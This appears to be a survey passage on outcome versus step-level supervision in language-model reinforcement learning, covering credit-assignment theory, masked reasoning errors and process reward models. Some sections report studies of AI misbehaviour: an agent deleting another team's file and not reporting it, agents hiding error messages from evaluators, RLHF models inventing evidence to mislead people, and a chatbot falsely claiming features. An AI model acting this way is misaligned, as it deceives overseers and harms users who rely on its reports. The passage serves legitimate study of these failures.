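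Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms in use, not a lack of information in the totals. But their result holds "up to polynomial factors", and those factors can be large. Ren and Xie (2026) calculate the difference in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, for tasks where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With $H$ steps, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with totals, compared with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with step rewards. For a task of fifty steps, that could mean fifty times as many attempts in the worst case, ignoring constants. Their hardest example has only one state at each step and no randomness in what follows an action, so the extra attempts are needed entirely because the rewards are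 added up.

The results also extend to preferences. Jia and colleagues assume that people choose between two attempts according to the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the attempts' total rewards. The error bound then depends on length and coverage in the same way, but it is multiplied by $V e^{2V}$, where *V* is the largest possible total. This factor is about 7 when *V* is 1 and about 1,200 when *V* is 3. An attempt that leads by 3 already wins 95% of comparisons, so it is hard to tell from a choice how large the lead is. Jia and colleagues say the exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, not from their method of proof.

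Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that gathers its own data. They again find that, with good coverage, totals are nearly as useful as step rewards. Their algorithm estimates step rewards and future returns together, because a learner that fits its reward model separately can get stuck. In their example, the learner's mistaken rewards lead it to avoid the attempts that would correct them, and no amount of further data of the same kind helps. This bears on RLHF because developers usually fit the reward model first.

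### What the theorem assumes about the score

In these theorems, the total is the sum of the true step rewards, exactly or on average, so step rewards and totals contain the same information in different forms. If the engineer never learns that the system discarded a genuine reading, the discard doesn't lower her approval, and the regression will correctly estimate its effect on approval as zero. The theorems therefore answer the claim that training cannot recover missing information (premise 3) only for errors that the score reflects. An engineer who read the full record could give step labels that contain information missing from the totals, but the theorems don't compare such labels with totals.

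Even when an error does affect the score, the total may not be a sum. A bridge verdict, like a mathematical proof, may be right only if every step is right, which makes success a product:

$$R=\prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h),\qquad r_h\in\{0,1\}.$$

Ren and Xie prove that a learner with a fixed dataset may then need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even with a $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ of at most 2. In their example, the learner must find a hidden sequence of correct actions, and nearly every attempt scores zero. At 30 steps, $2^H$ is about a billion. A language model usually starts from a much better position. If it gets each of 30 steps right 90% of the time, independently, about 4% of its attempts succeed, so training has successes to learn from. The result describes a worst case, but it explains why outcome training can stall on problems a model almost never solves.

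Treating the whole text so far as the state and giving the entire reward at the last token, as RLHF normally does, restores the sum. But then two attempts that differ in one early word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues note that covering states and actions in this setting amounts to covering whole attempts, which can be exponentially harder. In practice, developers keep collecting attempts from the current policy, so the data cover what it does now but may not cover a better approach it has never tried. The theorem is strong evidence against the general claim that totals are uninformative, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model can learn from them efficiently.

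Short tasks can be difficult too. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which *d* numbers describe the reward. With step rewards, known algorithms need roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. With only the total reward, the number of attempts any algorithm needs grows exponentially with *d*. The problem is as hard as a known search problem in which most actions earn the same reward, so trying them doesn't help find the better ones.

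### When an early step's effect fades

A step's effect on the final score can also be hard to detect when many steps follow it. Suppose each later step has a 5% chance of making a sound analysis unsound or an unsound one sound. After twenty such steps, an analysis that started sound and one that started unsound have similar chances of ending up sound.

*The Critical Horizon* measures this with a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, an upper limit on how much of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step survives each later step. In the example, $\eta=(1-2\times0.05)^2=0.81$, and after twenty steps at most 1.5% of the difference remains. If $\Delta^2$ is the difference immediately after step *t*, and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable chance of error, a learner that sees only final outcomes needs at least

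$$n\ge\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

attempts to tell whether the step was good, as long as $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is no more than 1. With $\Delta^2=0.1$ and a million attempts, the learner can trace outcomes back about 110 steps when $\eta$ is 0.9, but only 32 when it is 0.7. *The Critical Horizon* places these cases outside Jia and colleagues' guarantee, because coverage worsens exponentially as the process gets longer.

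Detecting an early mistake takes an enormous number of attempts when its effect on the outcome has become tiny. If later steps usually undo the mistake, failing to detect it has little effect on the final score. By contrast, a unit slip that carries through to the verdict keeps its full effect. Credit is harder to assign in a long task with many small errors, each of which lowers approval by a point or two. Together the errors could ruin the work, but identifying any one of them could take tens of thousands of attempts.

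Checks partway through a task shorten the distance between a step and the next score. When every step has the same $\eta$, spacing the checks evenly is best for the hardest-to-judge step. In a 100-step task with $\eta=0.9$, a single check at the midpoint reduces the minimum number of attempts needed to judge the earliest steps by a factor of nearly 200, provided the check detects the fault.

Repeating the same task is less effective, because attempts at it tend to fail in the same ways. If the outcomes of *W* attempts have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

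$$W_{\text{eff}}=\frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts, and never more than $1/\rho$. For a language model's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, *The Critical Horizon* found a correlation of about 0.49, which made any number of repeats worth about two independent attempts. This limit matters when the aim is to learn about a kind of step across many tasks. To find out how often the model succeeds from one particular point, separately sampled continuations are independent, and more of them do give a better answer.

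### Replaying a step

Continuing from the same point also separates a step's effect from everything that came before it. To test the unit slip, the developers could return to the moment before the conversion, continue some attempts with the slip and others with the correct value, and compare the approval rates. Zhang defines the effect of taking action *a* instead of a reference action *a′* as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{with }a)-R(\text{with }a')\;\big|\;\text{same state before the step}\big].$$

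In the survey's Proposition 1, Zhang shows that the average difference between such pairs is an unbiased estimate of this effect. Both continuations must use the same policy from then on and the same scoring method. The size of the effect depends on these choices, so a step has no single "credit". The slip has a large effect compared with the correct conversion, but a smaller one if the policy usually checks its arithmetic later.

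With approval rates of 80% and 60%, it takes 40 continuations on each side, or 80 in total, for the difference to reach two standard errors, compared with 260 ordinary attempts. If the slip occurs in only 1% of attempts, 80 continuations replace 2,400 attempts, because the developers don't have to wait for the slip to happen by itself. They do need to know which step to test. Testing fifty steps this way would take 4,000 continuations, each with a final score, which is practical if an automatic check does the scoring but not if an engineer does. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the number of continuations by testing only selected segments of an attempt. It compares success rates from the start and end of each segment and gives extra credit to segments that raise the rate. Other methods use similar estimates as rewards for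 each step.

Returning the system to the same state is difficult. For a mathematics solution, developers mostly give the model the same text again, though Zhang notes that this doesn't exactly reproduce the model's internal state and can add noise. If the system has edited a file or sent a message, developers also have to restore the file or undo the message.

Old records cannot always substitute for a replay. Zhang's Proposition 2 shows that a text history, the action taken and the final reward may not be enough to tell even whether the action helped or hurt. Suppose the system discards a reading in half of its assessments, and the engineer approves every one. The system bases each choice on information missing from the record, such as a sensor's fault log. In one case, it discards only faulty readings, and keeping them would have ruined those assessments. Discarding then raises approval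 by 50 percentage points on average compared with keeping. In another case, the readings it keeps are genuine and essential, while the ones it discards make no difference. Discarding then lowers approval by 50 points on average. The written records are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show whether discarding helps or hurts.

This affects some kinds of training more than others. In the example, the choice depends on the hidden fault log. When a policy chooses at random between two actions using only the recorded text, nothing hidden influences its choice, so comparing scores gives the action's average effect. This is usually the case when a language model trains on its own complete attempts. The risk is greater with records of other systems or human experts, who may have acted on something they didn't write down, and with agents whose developers shortened the history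 before storing it.

### When step labels save data

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) proposes a "training investment rule" to predict how much data step labels save. It applies to verifiers, which are models that judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. According to the rule, a verifier that learns from final answers needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as one that learns from labels on all *n* steps, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The saving exists only if different models can give the same answers through different intermediate steps, which Guo expects of almost all models in practical use.

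In Guo's experiment on the MATH benchmark, final answers required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels. The solutions averaged *n* = 14.3 steps, for which the $n/\ln n$ rule predicts a ratio of 5.4, or 4.1 after adjusting for mislabelled steps. But the rule doesn't follow from the bounds in Guo's theorem. With *T* examples, the error is at most $dn\ln(T/n)/T$ with step labels and at least $dn\ln T/T$ with final answers, where *d* measures the complexity of the models. For a given error, both bounds require a number of examples proportional to *n* times a logarithm, so they differ only by logarithmic factors and not by $n/\ln n$. The measured ratio is better evidence than the rule, but it comes from verifiers on one mathematics benchmark. Guo extends the rule to reinforcement learning by treating step rewards as equivalent to step labels and doesn't prove it separately for a policy.

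*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives reason to doubt that any single ratio will hold generally. It compares learning from examples that show the intermediate steps with learning from examples that show only the final output. If each step follows deterministically from the last, a learner that sees the steps needs the same number of examples however long the chain is, while a learner that sees only the output can need a number that grows in proportion to the chain's length. If the steps involve chance, as they do when a language model samples its words, no such general comparison holds, and the advantage of seeing the steps can be arbitrarily large for some kinds of model. These results are about learning from examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, the model's own steps are already visible and what's missing is whether they were right, so the advantage may not carry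 over.

How closely the outcome depends on the steps seems to matter more than length alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* gives a theoretical explanation for why models that learn only to predict whether an attempt succeeded also get better at finding wrong steps. If success depends largely on whether the steps are correct, and the outcome is hard to guess in other ways, a model that predicts it accurately must have information about the steps in its reasoning. The effect is weaker when the model can use a shortcut. For instance, if bridge assessments with long summaries nearly always passed, a model could predict approval from the summary's length without checking the conversion. The effect is also weaker when good steps often end in failure or bad ones in success, because a correct prediction of the outcome then carries less information about the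 steps.

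## Errors that a judgement of the finished work does not register

More attempts can make a unit slip rarer, because the engineer rejects bridge assessments more often when they contain one. More attempts don't help with masked, hidden, misjudged or delayed errors, because these don't lower her opinion of the assessment.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Masked errors are the easiest of these to study, because researchers can check solutions with correct answers for mistakes in the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues did this in 2022 with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They trained one copy of a language model on its own solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. They trained another copy to imitate full solutions written by people, which the researchers classify as process supervision although nobody marked individual steps. In the test, each model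 wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and the researchers took the most common answer as its final one. Annotators then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each model.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| On final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The models gave about the same number of wrong answers, but the one that learned from final answers reached more of its right answers through faulty reasoning. The size of that difference is uncertain because annotators disagreed about what counted as a mistake. That model's rate of 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. The other model's rate ranges from 4.8% to 18.0% on the same basis.

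The starting point also mattered. When Uesato and colleagues further trained the model that had imitated people, this time on final answers, its rate of wrong answers fell to 20.2%. Its rate of faulty reasoning rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which could easily be chance.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with people's marks on the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the network than working out the answer. When they rewarded the policy for high scores from this reward model instead of for right answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad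 behaviour can improve the result, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

### When training on answers also improves reasoning

More recent work explains why training on answers might improve reasoning in general. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, divide a model's attempts at a problem into those with sound reasoning and those with flawed reasoning. Let *p* be the share with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. If GRPO samples a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

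$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{flawed: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes sound reasoning more likely.

Suppose 40% of attempts use sound reasoning, and 90% of the sound attempts and 30% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. The average advantage is then 0.72 for sound attempts and −0.48 for flawed ones. But a third of the right answers come from flawed reasoning, and each of those attempts has an advantage of 0.92, the same as a sound attempt with the right answer.

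The result depends on how often flawed reasoning succeeds. A model is unlikely to guess that the answer to a problem is 1003, but it has a good chance of guessing correctly whether a bridge is safe. If a shortcut succeeds as often as sound reasoning, $\alpha-\beta$ is zero and training doesn't discourage the shortcut. If the shortcut succeeds more often, training teaches it. Wen and colleagues accept that this can happen when earlier training has left a model with a bias that by chance produces right answers.

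In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite case, in which a shortcut predicts the reward so well that sound reasoning adds nothing, and the shortcut is much easier to learn. They conclude that training on outcomes favours the shortcut, and that more data of the same kind won't change this. But most of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. The two theories are compatible, and which one applies depends on how often models succeed through bad reasoning in practice.

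Wen and colleagues tested this on AIME, a US school mathematics competition, by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. They measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts gives the right answer. As *K* grew, the original model caught up with the trained one, a pattern that other researchers had taken to mean that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning ability. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only attempts in which the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead for every *K* up to 1,024.

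A small AI model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The benefit was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which contains many physics problems, whereas the training data contained only mathematics.

*FAPO* (2025), which also used an AI judge, found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of attempts that reached the right answer, across a range of models. The share was highest early in training and fell considerably later, but not to zero. *FAPO* describes these attempts as stepping stones, since they let a model reach right answers before it can produce a fully correct solution. If so, penalising them all from the start could slow the early gains.

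Flaws that remain later in training are harder to remove. Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning and found that, after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time. A substantial share of the reasoning behind those answers was still flawed, but GRPO gets no training signal from a question once every attempt at it earns the same reward.

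*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes several kinds of flaw that a judgement of the finished work misses, based on a manual inspection of solutions from a model trained on outcomes. In one kind, the mistake does not affect the final answer. For example, the model finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value of *x*. In another, the model applies an operation without checking that it is valid, such as dividing by an expression that might be zero. The "miracle steps" of the title occur when a confused derivation is suddenly followed by the correct result, such as *x* = 1003, with no justification.

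Step-level feedback could help with all of these, because a competent reader could find each fault in the written solution. The wrong sign is easy to mark, but the missing check is harder because the reader has to notice something the model didn't write. Process reward models, which score each step automatically, are the usual way to give such feedback on a large scale.

### Why a proof checker leaves no masked errors

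Feedback at the end of a task can catch masked errors, as it does in formal proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof in a language that a computer can check, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted. A model that omits a condition or states the answer without deriving it gets no reward, even if the theorem is true.

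In Wen and colleagues' notation, a proof checker sets $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0. The average advantages become

$$\text{valid: }\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \text{invalid: }-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

If 10% of a model's proofs are valid, each valid proof has an advantage of 3 and each invalid one an advantage of −0.33. No invalid proof gets a positive advantage, even though the reward is one bit for the whole attempt. Masked errors therefore come from checking only the answer, and giving the reward earlier or in smaller pieces is only one way to deal with them.

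Lean checks a proof only against the theorem as formally stated. If the formal statement leaves out a condition from the original problem, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", so training must not reward proofs that contain it. A correct proof can also be needlessly long or hard to understand.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. For the bridge, a program could check every calculation between the readings and the verdict, but not whether the sensor was faulty when the system discarded its reading.

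### Agents that take shortcuts

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can produce an acceptable result in an unacceptable way. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

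OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Of Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Shortcuts are still common in some current models and rare in others, even among models from the same company. Because the test measures finished models, it doesn't show whether the cheating came from rewards for outcomes, human preferences or some other part of training.

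Someone who read the agent's log could mark the deletion as wrong, so step-level feedback could discourage it. But the reader would have to know that another team needed the file. Without that information, deleting the largest file in the store looks like a sensible way to free up space.

### Errors the evaluator cannot see

The engineer has the same problem when she reads only a verdict and a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF rewards in such cases. Let $G$ be the true value of an attempt, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the evaluator expects it to have, given the part she sees. She may overestimate or underestimate it:

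$$E^{+}=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^{-}=\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}}).$$

For a policy $\pi$, let $\bar E^{+}(\pi)$ and $\bar E^{-}(\pi)$ be the averages of these errors over its attempts. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average apparent value. RLHF favours policies with a high $J_{\text{obs}}$, because the evaluator can express a preference only about what she sees and believes. Lang and colleagues compare the resulting policy with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that is truly best, and define two failures:

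$$\text{Deceptive inflation: }\bar E^{+}(\pi)>\bar E^{+}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \text{ and }\ J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$$\text{Overjustification: }\bar E^{-}(\pi)<\bar E^{-}(\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \text{ and }\ J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better because evaluators overestimate its work more than before. In overjustification, the policy corrects evaluators' underestimates but makes the work worse in doing so. A model can meet either definition without intending to deceive anyone.

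Suppose an assessment can be worth anything from 0 to 10, and the engineer sees a short summary that reports no problems. If there were no problems, the assessment is worth 9. If the system left something out, it is worth 2. If she thinks the chance of an omission is *q*, the assessment's expected value to her is 9(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, which is 9 − 7*q*.

On one bridge, a reading conflicts with the others. The best the system can do is report the conflict, which makes the assessment worth 6, and it appears to be worth 6. If the system leaves the reading out, the assessment is worth only 2 but appears to be worth 9 − 7*q*. The engineer prefers the assessment that omits the reading if *q* is below 43%, so in that case training on her preferences produces deceptive inflation.

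On another bridge, all the readings are routine, and a short summary is honest and worth 9. The system could instead document every routine check. This would take time away from studying the cracks and reduce the value to 7, but the engineer could see that nothing was missing. If *q* is above 29%, the short summary seems worth less than 7 to her, so she prefers the full documentation. Training on her preferences then produces overjustification.

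| Chance of an omission, in her view | Apparent value of a short, clean summary | What training favours when a reading conflicts | What training favours when all is routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 | Hiding it | A short summary |
| 35% | 6.55 | Hiding it | Excessive documentation |
| 50% | 5.5 | Reporting it | Excessive documentation |

The engineer cannot get the right behaviour on both bridges by being more or less suspicious. Being more suspicious prevents the omission but encourages the system to waste effort reassuring her.

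Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 4.5. It assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If the policy that looks best to her isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that the apparent value differs from the true value by exactly the two kinds of error:

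$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi).$$

The favoured policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy but a lower $J$, so its $\bar E^{+}-\bar E^{-}$ must also be higher. This means that it has more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same preferences.

Lang and colleagues also simulated an agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent learned to suppress error messages when the simulated evaluator wasn't suspicious enough of a log without them. In another version, a sceptical evaluator led it to print long logs that nobody wanted. The agent's behaviour switched where the theory predicted in every case in the first version and in all but four in the second. The simulations are very small and use a formula in place of a human evaluator, so they confirm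 the mechanism but don't show how common it is in commercial systems.

Developers could try to correct for what evaluators can't see by modelling what evaluators believe when they read each summary. In four small tests, this produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. Even a perfect model of the engineer's beliefs may not be enough. If harmless and dangerous omissions lead to identical summaries, then however many comparisons she makes, developers can learn from her choices only the average value of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

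Grading the steps described in the summary wouldn't help either, because the engineer needs to see the full record and the original folder of reports. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few time-consuming inspections of everything with many quicker partial ones. They also suggest letting evaluators question the system about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to ensure the answers reflect what the model has learned.

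### Errors the evaluator sees and accepts

People can also approve a wrong answer when they have the information they need to judge it. In the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes this worse, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

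For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's ratings of arguments on this task and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they imitated evaluators' habits. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

They then asked 35 people to judge the answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators could read the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct:

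| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved the models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, although the models hardly became more accurate. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF and tested them slightly more, so the rise wasn't due to evaluators making less effort.

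Answers became more persuasive after RLHF. Models already invented evidence before RLHF, but evaluators found the evidence they invented afterwards more convincing. The later arguments were also less likely to contradict themselves. Programs became harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, despite being wrong. In one example, the program from after RLHF passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, which had failed the evaluator's first test.

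In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The reward models for the questions never received the passage. The model that answered the questions received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, out of an average of about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, this was too little to determine the answer. After training, the model nearly always chose the same letter. The training gave it little opportunity to become more accurate, but it could still learn to sound convincing.

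Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With parts of the passages removed again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the change of model or prompt must have made some difference too. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the study with people. For programming, they found that the original training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

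The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. That fairly describes much human evaluation, but it also means that the reward model was given the argument for a conclusion without the evidence behind it, so much of this result concerns hidden errors.

The people in the study did have the passage, and the trained models still misled them more often. The false-positive rates are therefore good evidence that these particular models had become more persuasive when wrong, but much weaker evidence that RLHF would have this effect if the reward model could check the answers. The original experiments support this reading, because models that Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less.

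Marking each step would not help an evaluator who believes an invented quotation, or the engineer who trusts a weak growth estimate. More time would let the evaluator look for the quotation in the passage. For programs, a larger set of tests would help more than another reading of the code.

### When experts disagree

More skilled evaluators don't necessarily agree on what counts as an error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists worked separately and used the same rubric of eight safety and quality factors.

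Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and highest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

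Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews revealed three coherent approaches, one that put safety first, one that emphasised keeping the person engaged, and one that gave more weight to culture. These led to different ratings of the same answer. Jafari and colleagues therefore object to averaging the ratings. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 5 because it keeps a distressed person talking and another gives it 2 because it doesn't direct them to emergency help, the average of 3.5 represents neither view.

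Three psychiatrists are too few to show how the profession would divide. But the study is a useful test of richer feedback, because the psychiatrists gave each answer eight ratings instead of one. They still disagreed, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that they relied more on an overall sense of risk than on the separate factors. Marking each sentence would probably reproduce the same disagreement. Developers would still have to decide which approach the model should follow, or whether it should follow different ones for different people.

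### Errors that appear after the judgement

The psychiatrists also couldn't see what would happen to a person who acted on an answer. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a way to give evaluators this kind of information. After a user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a model simulates the consequences, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing them.

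The method separates the evaluator's opinion of the future from the chatbot's influence on that opinion. Let *s* be the state of the world after the conversation, and $EU(s)$ the benefit that the user can expect in that state. In a simplified form, the values behind immediate and delayed feedback are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^{H}}\big[EU(s)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s)\big].$$

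The first average is over $b^{H}$, the person's beliefs after the conversation, so a chatbot can raise the value by making the person too optimistic. The second is over $P^{W}$, the simulator's beliefs. False claims in the conversation can't change these beliefs if the simulator works out the facts without seeing the conversation.

Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the user had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, served as the user, the evaluator and the simulator. To train smaller models, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for each task, plus 1,000 for validation.

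The user's benefit was scored by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the user's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

Training the chatbot on immediate feedback raised users' satisfaction but pushed their actual benefit below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Training it on hindsight feedback raised the average benefit above zero. In one example, a user wanted a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of the options had it, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did. Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots on people and found that hindsight training improved both satisfaction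 and actual benefit.

The main training results still depend on one AI model to simulate what users want, what they do and how they feel about the result. They show that the method works when these simulated reactions are reasonable, but real customers may be more suspicious, or may never discover that a product lacks a feature. Shopping is also unusually easy to simulate, because the simulator can look up in a table whether a television has 8K resolution and doesn't have to predict anything difficult.

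A bridge is a harder case. In a simulator that uses the system's own growth rate of 8 mm a year, the 10 mm crack will reach 26 mm after two years, still short of the dangerous 30 mm, and the engineer will approve the verdict with more confidence than before. If the real rate rises to 12 mm a year, the crack will reach 30 mm after about 20 months. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator still removes the incentive to mislead, because the system's claims can't affect the simulation. That is true, but the simulator won't correct an honest mistake that it shares with the system.

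A simulator that tried a range of growth rates would do better, because it would show the engineer how much the verdict depended on the uncertain rate. The bridge would become unsafe within the two years whenever the rate was above 10 mm a year. Seeing this, she might prefer an assessment that recommended another inspection after a year.

Step-level feedback on the day of the assessment can't establish whether the estimate of crack growth was right. To find out, the engineer has to wait to see how the crack grows or use a simulator that she has good reason to trust. If she knows how cracks behave, she could still usefully mark the estimate as poorly supported.

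## Scoring every step with process reward models

A unit error in a bridge assessment is visible in the written working, unlike the future growth of a crack. A process reward model automates the search for such errors. It takes the task and the work so far and scores each step, so there is no need to infer from thousands of final scores which step went wrong. The model learns to score from examples with labelled steps, and much of the research is about where those labels come from.

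### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues collected the best-known human labels, a dataset called PRM800K. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative step. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also moved the solution forward. The labellers had the right answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

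Labels on obvious mistakes teach a reward model little. The researchers therefore chose to label solutions that their latest reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

Lightman and colleagues tested the process reward model with best-of-*N* selection. GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score, which was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. The chosen solutions had the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers are right, did much worse, and only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics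 exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison is inexact. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used their large process reward model to label the same solutions in different ways. Step labels again worked best. These labels also stopped at the first mistake, so the two kinds of label gave the same information about correct solutions. For wrong solutions, the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. This is good evidence that knowing the location helps a reward model learn, at least in mathematics.

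Human step-level feedback can also improve ordinary prose. Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced fine-grained RLHF in a 2023 paper. They asked people to mark errors in paragraph-length answers and trained three reward models on the marks. The first scored short stretches of text for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, the second scored each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. The policy's reward was a weighted sum of the three scores. This method outperformed training with preferences between whole answers, in both automatic and human evaluations. Developers could also change the style of the answers by adjusting the weights; for example, more weight on relevance made the answers shorter.

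This design scores missing information on the whole answer, which is useful because an omission is not located in any one sentence. Finer feedback therefore suits some errors better than others, even when the same people give all of it.

### Labels from sampled continuations

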